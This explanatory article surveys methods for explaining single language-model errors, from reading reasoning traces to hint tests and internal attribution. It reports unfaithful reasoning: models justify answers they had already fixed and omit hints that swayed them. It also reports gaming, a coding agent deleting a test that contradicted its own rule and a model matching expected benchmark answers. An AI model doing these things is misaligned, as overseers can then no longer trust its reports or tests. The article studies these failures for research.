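# Explaining individual AI errors through reasoning traces and internal attribution

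## What it takes to explain one error

Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give wrong answers, and sometimes take harmful actions when they control software. Evaluations measure how often this happens across a test, whereas explaining an individual error means working out how the model came to produce one particular wrong answer.

Investigators can read the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it wrote before reaching its answer. They can alter the question or the trace and run the model again. If they have access to the network, they can also measure the numbers inside it and follow the output back to the parts that produced it. The difficulty in all of this work is that a reasoning trace reads like a person's account of their own thinking, but nothing in how a model works guarantees that the account is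 true.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model operates on chunks of text called tokens. Many are whole words, and others are fragments or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

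These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The values at a particular layer and token position are the model's activations. Each layer has two parts. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total for the token. Following earlier work, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this total the residual stream. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which starts with the same embedding in "river bank" and in a sentence about depositing money. By the last layer, its activations in the two contexts are very different because "river" has influenced one set and "money" the other.

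After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is a setting called temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three tokens. At a temperature of 1, logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.50 at a temperature of 2. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

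The explanation of an error depends partly on the random draw. If the wrong token had a probability of 0.1, much of the explanation is bad luck, and a second run would probably come out differently. If it had a probability of 0.9, the network strongly favoured the mistake. Researchers often remove the randomness by always taking the token with the highest logit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method when collecting failures from small open models on four benchmarks.

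### Reasoning traces and agents

The model generates a reasoning trace the same way, token by token. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the practice dates from 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked them to "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write reasoning traces without being prompted to.

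Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so attention heads can draw on the trace when the model computes its answer. They can also bypass the trace and draw on the original question. A trace can help even when it contains no readable reasoning. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in its place. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

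A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command on the user's computer. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt grows too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A wrong action can therefore originate many steps before anyone sees it, perhaps in a tool's output or in a fact lost when the prompt was shortened.

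### Three tickets for £41

In an invented example, adult tickets cost £17, child tickets £12, and each order has a £5 booking fee. A user asks a model what three adults pay. The right answer is 3 × 17 + 5 = 56, but the model writes "3 × 12 + 5 = 41" and answers £41.

It looks as if the trace has already given the explanation, namely that the model used the child price. But at least three different accounts fit the same line of text:

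- It read the wrong price. The activations correctly represented three adults, but the attention heads brought forward the 12 where they should have brought forward the 17.
- It misunderstood the question. The activations represented a party of three children, and for them £12 is the right price.
- It had settled on 41 before writing the sum. Some quick internal calculation had already produced the total, and the model then wrote a sum that reaches it.

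Tan and colleagues say they look inside models because the same wrong behaviour can have different causes. The network may have given too little weight to a relevant token or too much to an irrelevant one, or its internal representations may be biased. Asking the model afterwards what happened only produces more text from the same process.

Researchers have observed a model doing something close to what the third account describes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it a calculation it could not do directly, along with an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate number that would produce it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning arrived at the new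 one. If a user added "I make it £41" to the ticket question, a model could work backwards from £41 in the same way.

Early commitment also occurs without a hint. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict the final answers of five small models before they had written any reasoning. They measured the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the wrong answer, some models made up facts to support it, in one case that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The "12" in the ticket sum could have been made up in the same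 way.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted the model Qwen3-4B after every sentence of its trace and made it answer immediately. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. In work on agents, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's activations, before it produced any reasoning tokens, could sometimes be used to predict whether it would call a tool.

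*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), however, reports the opposite of what early commitment predicts, from a similar check on a model trained to reason through medical exam questions. So the third account is true of some models on some tasks. Cox and colleagues' results suggest that it is most likely to hold when a model can answer without the trace, as many models can for a sum this small.

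### Locating, causing, repairing

People want explanations for different reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses, including learning to make better decisions, assigning blame to a component, and persuasion. A useful explanation of an AI error should show where the error occurred, identify a cause, and suggest a fix. An explanation can do one of these without doing the others.

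Locating the error means finding the earliest point at which the output went wrong. In the ticket sum, that is the token "12" (assuming the model treats the number as one token), since the arithmetic after it is correct. This point is harder to identify in real cases. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the first wrong token in each failure, then had people check the cases where at least two models agreed. Even an exact location doesn't rule out any of the three accounts. If the answer 41 was already fixed inside the model, the cause came before the first wrong token.

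A cause has to pass a counterfactual test, meaning that the error would not have occurred if the cause had been different. A useful test makes a change for which the rival accounts predict different results. One such change is to replace "12" with "17" in the model's own sum and let it continue. If the sum produces the answer, the model should now write 56. If 41 was fixed in advance, it may still write 41. Reversing the order of the two prices in the question can help separate the remaining accounts. A model that wrongly took whichever price came last would now take £17, whereas one that had mistaken the adults for children would still take £12. Raising the child price to £13 would be a poor test, because an answer of £44 would be consistent with all three accounts.

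Researchers can run the same kind of test inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

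Facts that explain little can pass the counterfactual test. The £41 would also have disappeared if the theatre had no child price or the user had asked about something else. Tan and colleagues guard against this by requiring that replacing the wrong token with a particular correct one return the model to a correct course. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures passed this and their other filters. The test can also miss a real contributor when there is more than one route to the same output. In the Dallas example, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" existed alongside the route through Texas. If either of two routes would be enough on its own, blocking one leaves the output unchanged, even if that route was contributing. Sampled outputs also vary by chance, so investigators who use them need to compare rates over many runs. In systems of several agents, researchers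 call a step a decisive error if correcting it would have turned failure into success.

A repair is a change that prevents the error. Tan and colleagues ranked input tokens by influence and found that hiding the top two or so, on average, was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token. Deleting the child price might likewise fix the ticket question, but later customers may need that price. A repair can also work even if nobody understands the error. Telling the model to check its sum against the question might correct the answer to £56 under any of the three accounts, so its success would not show which account was right.

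### Plausible and faithful explanations

"It used the child price" is a convincing explanation partly because people make that mistake. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse here. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that a judge could rely on a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and so let it influence a legal decision.

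When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. Asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the researchers found two parallel paths inside the network. One estimated the total at about 92, the other worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. In the researchers' account, a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. The sum in the ticket example could likewise differ from the model's actual computation, even though its wrong number makes it look candid.

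Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribed what the model had used. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. The practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or input.

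*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they check explanations using indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. Many researchers skip these checks. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed explicitly treat the chain of thought as a way of interpreting the model. It recommends against accepting a trace as sufficient without further checks, such as the counterfactual tests described above.

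### The run and the training behind it

A person asking why the model said £41 may want to know about that one run or about why models make this kind of mistake, and the answers can be quite different. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives both for hallucination, the invention of false information. The general cause lies in training, which rewards a model for always guessing the next word. A particular hallucination can have a much more specific cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku has an internal mechanism that by default makes it say it lacks the information to answer, and features that respond to familiar names switch this mechanism off. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the mechanism can switch off by mistake, and the model makes something up. The researchers produced this effect on purpose by activating the "known answer"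 features, which made the model state that Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it, plays chess.

The two kinds of cause need different tests and different repairs. To show that a habit from training caused the ticket error, researchers would have to train the model differently, or at least compare versions from different stages of training. To explain the single run, they can leave the model unchanged and vary the prompt, the trace or the activations. Finding the habit also does little to explain the single case, because a model that often picks up the last price in a list might have gone wrong for another reason this time.

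The easiest evidence to obtain is text: the question, the trace and the answer. Controlled edits, in which an investigator changes one thing and reruns the model, often require only permission to query it. Measuring internals usually requires the network's parameters, which most leading developers do not release. Investigators of real incidents have to reconstruct the failure from logs, replays and whatever the developer discloses. In multi-agent systems, the logs also include messages between agents, so investigators have to find both which agent first made the error and which agents passed it on. Even the text may be incomplete. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw reasoning traces. In Bolin's description of Codex, the program on the user's computer receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that only the server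 can read.

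## Finding the first wrong step by reading the reasoning trace

The quickest way to look for the source of a wrong answer is to read the reasoning trace from the top and stop at the first incorrect step. The ticket example has only one step to check, but a trace for a hard problem can have hundreds, including guesses that the model later abandons. Researchers have therefore developed ways to check traces in bulk.

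### Checking a trace step by step

Before anyone can check the steps in a trace, someone has to decide where each one begins and ends. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) counts every sentence as a step. Other researchers split the trace at line breaks or equations. The choice limits how precisely an error can be located. If a step is a whole paragraph, a reader who knows that step 4 is wrong still has to find the mistake inside it.

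People can judge the steps themselves, but this is slow and takes expertise. A faster option is a judge model, a language model that receives the question and the numbered steps and replies with the number of the first incorrect one. It works on any subject, though it can make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

Another option is a process reward model, which gives every step a score. The name comes from training, where developers use the scores to reward good steps as well as good answers. Lightman and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on about 800,000 human judgements of steps in maths solutions. Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided human labels in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after step k, had a model finish it N times, and counted how many completions reached the known right answer:

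score(k) = (number of completions that reach the right answer) / N

The process reward model learns to predict such scores from the text alone. An investigator can then set a threshold and treat the earliest step that scores below it as the first wrong step. But the scores measure the chance of success from that point rather than whether the step is correct, so a mistake the model usually recovers from will score well, and a correct step may score badly if it leads into a difficult calculation.

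Rewarding only the final answer leaves wrong steps uncorrected. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which people labelled the errors in solutions to grade-school problems. Models rewarded for answers got about as many problems wrong as models rewarded for steps, but the answer-rewarded models reached more of their right answers through wrong steps. The published training recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, rewards the answer and its format and ignores the content of the trace.

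A formal checker is a program that tests each step against fixed rules. It's fast and consistent, but it can only catch errors the rules cover. A program that checked only arithmetic would accept "3 × 12 + 5 = 41" because the sum is correct. To find the mistake, it would need a rule that a total for adults must use the adult price.

### Benchmarks for finding the first mistake

Tyen and colleagues published an early test of judge models, BIG-Bench Mistake, in 2023. It contains 2,186 traces from Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, each labeled with the location of the first mistake, if any. GPT-4, the best model they tried, gave the right location only 52.9% of the time. For traces with wrong answers, the researchers also had a model replace the marked step with a different one and continue from there, which corrected some of the answers.

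ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has 3,400 maths solutions, many to competition problems, in which experts marked the earliest error. A model has to name that step or report that every step is correct. Its score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with its accuracy on sound ones (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model therefore scores zero if it accepts everything or objects to everything. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Both models are now two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Later benchmarks use harder material. For Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues, 2025), annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the steps of frontier models' solutions to recent, open-ended maths problems.

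In all three benchmarks, a high score means a model's reading of the text agrees with the labels. The labels mark where the written argument goes wrong, but they don't show whether that error caused a wrong final answer.

### Sorting thousands of failures

Developers often want to know which mistakes a model makes repeatedly, but they may have thousands of failed runs to go through. NVIDIA released an open-source tool for this, AutoFA, in November 2026. According to PyTorchKR's *AutoFA* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the release, the tool assigns each failure a cause from an existing list and has a coding agent read the traces for patterns missing from that list. The agent writes a Python detector for each new pattern, which developers can run on the next version of the model to see whether the failure has become rarer.

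One of NVIDIA's examples comes from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was asked to name the line that always stays above the others. In its trace, the model correctly concluded that there was no such line, because the blue one overtakes the yellow one. It then reasoned that the expected answer to a benchmark question is usually a line, and it named the yellow one in all three attempts. Without the trace, the answer "yellow" would have looked like a misread chart. NVIDIA attributes 21% of the model's CharXiv failures to this habit of relying on what benchmark answers usually look like. It suspects that the habit comes from training data in which "none" is rarely the right answer, but the traces can't confirm this.

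The other example shows how much the classification of an error depends on the person or model doing it. GLM-5.3, working as a coding agent, had to let users of a scripting language replace one character in a string. Reading position −1 already returned the last character, but the task didn't say what writing to position −1 should do. The agent saw that arrays treated this as an error and applied the same rule to strings. Later it wrote a test in which the replacement worked, concluded that the test was wrong, and deleted it. A hidden test then checked that writing to position −1 worked. NVIDIA classes this as a model inventing a rule and defending it against the evidence, a pattern it found in 9 of GLM-5.3's 35 failures on the benchmark. Someone else could reasonably blame the task for leaving the rule out.

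NVIDIA wants each category to cover a meaningful share of failures, be clear enough that reviewers agree on it, and be useful for deciding what to do next. On 4,110 failures by the Nemotron model, AutoFA produced 31 categories that met NVIDIA's quality standard, while an agent that wrote its detectors in a single attempt produced one. NVIDIA chose both the data and the judge for this comparison. A category can meet all three requirements even if no one has shown that its pattern caused the failures.

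Some failures come from a faulty task, grader or reference answer rather than from the model. In NVIDIA's example analysis of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, PyTorchKR counted 62 failures, from just ten problems, that the judge model classified as correct answers rejected by the grader. The only overall rates available are in Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary of NVIDIA's post, so they need some caution. It attributes 11% of CharXiv failures to wrong reference answers, and 8% of failures across four visual benchmarks to faults in the task or the grader. If those figures are right, an investigator should check the answer key before searching a trace for the model's mistake.

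### Mistakes that disappear along the way

A trace that ends correctly can also contain a wrong step. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe what they call silent error correction, drawing on cases documented by Arcuschin and colleagues. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It gives the hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change. Using 16 would give a perimeter of 33, but the model correctly answers 30.

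The 13 must have come from something other than the written result. The model may have worked it out again from the question, or recalled that 5, 12 and 13 go together. Either way, the first wrong step in this trace didn't make the answer wrong. Suppose the model had then made an addition error and answered 31. A judge model looking for the first wrong step would still pick the 16, and a developer might try to improve the model's use of Pythagoras' theorem when the fault was in its addition.

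A careful reader can at least notice that 16 has become 13. Barez and colleagues contrast this with latent shortcuts, where the model reaches its answer by a route it never writes down. The trace can then be perfectly coherent, so reading alone won't reveal the shortcut.

Automatic checks for contradictions can miss the visible cases too. Şenol and colleagues used a classifier to check whether neighbouring sentences in a trace contradicted each other. Across seven models and four benchmarks, they found no significant correlation between the resulting coherence score and accuracy. Each of their 28 data points is an average for one model on one benchmark, so the result doesn't rule out a link within individual traces. But the method would never compare the 16 with the 13 if another sentence stood between them.

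### Right answers with invalid traces

Silent corrections are hard to count because ordinary traces are free-form prose, and a program can't reliably tell whether each step follows. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this problem by using iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school maths problems in which all quantities and the dependencies between them are known in advance.

In the running example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Each sentence of the trace must define one quantity and give it a letter, as in "Define Salt Marsh's Manatee as A; so A = 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21". All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 makes 16.

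The checker is a program that applies four tests. Each letter must be defined before the model uses it, each step must use exactly the quantities that the problem requires, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. A trace that passes all four is valid. The program checks the answer separately. In a problem with 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands per manatee, a step fails if it uses the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands, even though the result is the same.

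The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems that take up to 15 operations to solve. Every trace in the training data was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several levels of difficulty, going up to 23 operations. Their counts for the main model, with the number of wrong answers with valid traces worked out from the totals where necessary, were as follows:

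| Operations | Right answer, valid trace | Right answer, invalid trace | Wrong answer, valid trace | Wrong answer, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 |
| 20 | 3,154 | 256 | 132 | 554 |
| 23 | 1,626 | 750 | 109 | 1,611 |

On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long hardly changed these shares. A second training run was about ten points less accurate on the hardest problems, but the share of right answers with invalid traces was almost the same.

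Nearly half of the 750 traces behind the 31.6% figure failed because the checker couldn't parse them. In one, the model had written a capital U for a lower-case u, which a human reader would probably forgive. Another 384 traces, or 16% of all right answers at that level, looked fine on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Almost all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, as in the ticket sum. None of the 750 contained an arithmetic error.

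Most of the models' wrong inputs were harmless by coincidence. In 353 of 377 cases, the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, or the model later multiplied the result by zero. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. They would be rarer in everyday arithmetic. Because of these coincidences, anyone who follows the written calculations still arrives at the right answer, unlike in the triangle example. The model may have computed what it wrote and reached the right answer by luck, or it may have used the right quantity internally and written the wrong letter.

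In one problem about school supplies, the model's first wrong step did not affect its final answer, which was correct. The number of document boxes in a certain backpack was supposed to equal the number of classrooms at Pinnacle High, which was 0. The model wrote 17, a value it had just calculated for something else, but it never used that number again. A few steps later it took the stationery count for the wrong type of backpack. This error did not change the result either, because the model multiplied the count by the number of backpacks of the right type, which was 0.

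### Training on scrambled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also tested how much the readable content of a trace contributes to the answer. They shuffled the tokens of each trace's opening sentences together into a single block, then trained models on these traces. The trained models wrote their own scrambled block followed by normal sentences, so none of their traces passed the checker.

With the first 10% of sentences scrambled, accuracy was as good as with clean traces, at 98.5% for 15 operations and 60.1% for 23. Because the scrambling ended at sentence boundaries, it affected about a fifth of the tokens, but most of each trace remained intact and could have accounted for the accuracy. With 30% scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 74.9%, still far above the 24.7% of a model trained to answer with no trace. So the model was getting a good deal of help from traces that a reader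 could follow only in part. Scrambling half or more of the sentences removed the advantage on problems harder than those in training.

Other models learned from traces that belonged to different problems. They answered 82% of problems correctly within the training range, compared with 88% for the model without traces. Most of those problems were short, and the models could solve them without writing anything useful. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy with the swapped traces fell to 20%, not far above the 15% that a program could get by always answering 0.

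Short traces with only relevant steps can also mislead a reader, because they may reflect how the model was trained rather than planning. Earlier researchers had taken such traces from iGSM models as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. Only 40% of its own traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model. When they changed only the question at the end of a problem, the standard model sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question needed. An irrelevant step in a failed trace may therefore be a result of training rather than a sign that the model misunderstood the question.

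Puduppully and colleagues write that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and they did not measure whether the traces faithfully recorded the model's computation. They also warn against applying results from small models on artificial problems directly to frontier systems.

At 23 operations, the step checker flagged 94% of the traces that led to wrong answers. It missed the rest partly because it doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, which a person could have checked. But almost a third of all the traces it flagged had led to the right answer. Reading a trace can show where the text departs from a correct solution, often very precisely, but it can't show that the model would have got the answer right had that step been correct. To test that, someone has to change the step and run the model again.

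## Testing whether the reasoning trace produced the wrong answer

Rerunning a model with something changed can show which route led to its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) labels the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In a faithful run, the prompt affects the answer only through the trace (P → C → A). But the attention heads that compute the answer can also draw on the prompt directly (P → A), and a run can use both routes at once. If the answer came mostly through the direct route, correcting a wrong step in the trace won't correct the answer.

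### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues require three properties of a faithful trace. It is sufficient if someone who knows the trace can tell what the answer will be. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that falls to zero when only one answer is possible. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer for someone who already knows the trace:

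I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which also seeing the prompt would reduce the remaining uncertainty. (Statisticians would also call this property "sufficient", so the terms are easy to confuse.) A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer. An investigator could estimate entropy and mutual information, which describe patterns across many runs, from transcripts alone, but testing necessity requires intervening on the trace.

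In the ticket example, the model wrote "3 × 12 + 5 = 41" and answered £41. The trace looks sufficient because the sum is enough to predict the answer, and complete because the price list would add nothing to that prediction. It would look that way even if the user had written "I make it £41" and the model had worked backwards to a sum that fits. Replacing the 12 with 17 and letting the model continue tests whether the sum was necessary. If the model still answers £41, the answer may have come by another route.

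All three properties concern how the answer depends on the trace, and none covers why the model wrote that trace. If the edited run ends at £56, the model was using its sum, but the 12 could still have come from a misread price, a misunderstood question or the user's £41. To find out which, an investigator also has to change the prompt.

Jia and colleagues also measure the two routes inside the network. They block attention from the answer's tokens to the prompt, or to the trace, and record how much the answer's probabilities change. Separately, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's embedding, and what share of that sensitivity falls on the trace. To check these measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's trace credited the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The entropy and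 sensitivity measures ranked the models in that order, but the attention-blocking measure of necessity reversed it. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. Blocking attention to the prompt is also incomplete, because the activations at the trace's positions can still carry information from the prompt that the written words do not.

### Planting a hint

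A hint test starts from a cause that the investigator has planted. The model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If its answer switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. Researchers usually report a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose trace credits the hint) / (all switched answers)

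Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

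In April 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model disclosed what influenced its answer.

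Those two models are near the low end for acknowledging hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The total of 41,832 runs matches one run without a hint and six with hints for each model and question. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Models acknowledged the hint in their traces at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by hint, from 35.5% for consistency hints to 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer for the model to agree with.

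These rates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When Young had three automatic classifiers label the same 10,276 cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on sycophancy hints some of them agreed hardly more often than chance. The rates also depend on which text the investigator reads. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. A simpler explanation than Young's, which is that models suppress what they have recognised, is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, anyone who can't see the raw trace will miss many of the acknowledgements.

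Another study that Young cites is more hopeful for explaining errors. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The 94.6% rate is far above the 39% for the same model, so a rate from one kind of question doesn't reliably predict the rate for another. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

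In a real failure nobody has planted an influence, so the investigator has to remove a suspected one and see whether the error goes away. If deleting "I make it £41" changes the answer to £56, the remark was a cause, regardless of the explanation in the trace.

### Cutting the trace short

An investigator can also stop the trace partway without changing the prompt. They keep the first few steps, make the model answer immediately, and repeat this from later and later points. If the model already gives its final answer after step 2 of 20, it didn't need the other 18 steps to reach it. Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models in 2023. They also added mistakes to the traces and reworded them, and found that the traces' influence on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. Datta and colleagues did the same kind of early stopping with Qwen3-4B, interrupting it after every sentence.

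A forced answer shows what the model can output when its reasoning is cut off, but not whether it would have settled on that answer if it had continued. Without interrupting the trace, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to identify when the model commits to an answer. At the end of each step, they took activations from every second layer of the network and converted them into token probabilities, as the model does after its last layer. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the written trace yet.

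Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches that the researchers' detectors flagged, the signal had already settled while the trace continued with what looked like deliberation. Much of this text did not help produce the answer. Replacing it with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Readers would have trouble identifying such text, since three judge models that saw only the text put 82% of the inspected cases in a different category.

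Some of the results behind the average are odd. On a benchmark of exam questions called MMLU-Pro, agreement was 90% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19% for the 14-billion version and 90% for the 32-billion version. It seems unlikely that the 14-billion version reasons so differently from the other two, and the measure may be affected by how each model formats its answers. Another limitation is that the method tracks the probability of the correct answer. To find out when a model settled on £41, an investigator would have to track the probability of that wrong answer instead, and the published figures might not hold for that.

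### Inserting an error

Researchers can cut a trace short to test whether the model needs the rest of it, or insert an error to test whether the model follows what is already there. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that had led to right answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 in a maths problem, or add a confident statement that the wrong option is correct in a multiple-choice question.

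The model could then ignore the corrupted step, point out the mistake and fix it, or follow the mistake to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of runs in which each of three small models followed the mistake.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
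| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

With no planted error, Gemma answered 86.5% of GSM8K questions correctly, 74.8% of MMLU questions and 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. The harder the questions were for it, the more often it followed a planted error. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where every question has four options. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of runs on high-school psychology and 53.7% on "global facts". The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, followed planted errors much less often, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty.

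Jia and Mu point out a flaw in their comparison between benchmarks. They had altered numbers on GSM8K and words on the other two, so the kind of error could have caused the difference. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Misleading statements on GSM8K carried through only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. In a statistical model of all the runs, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The kind of error still mattered within the multi-step arithmetic, where misleading statements carried through in only 18.6% of runs, so an error had to affect the calculation to do much harm.

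Two human annotators checked a random sample of runs from BIG-Bench Hard, the benchmark with the highest rate, and judged that 24% followed the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The benchmarks ranked in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

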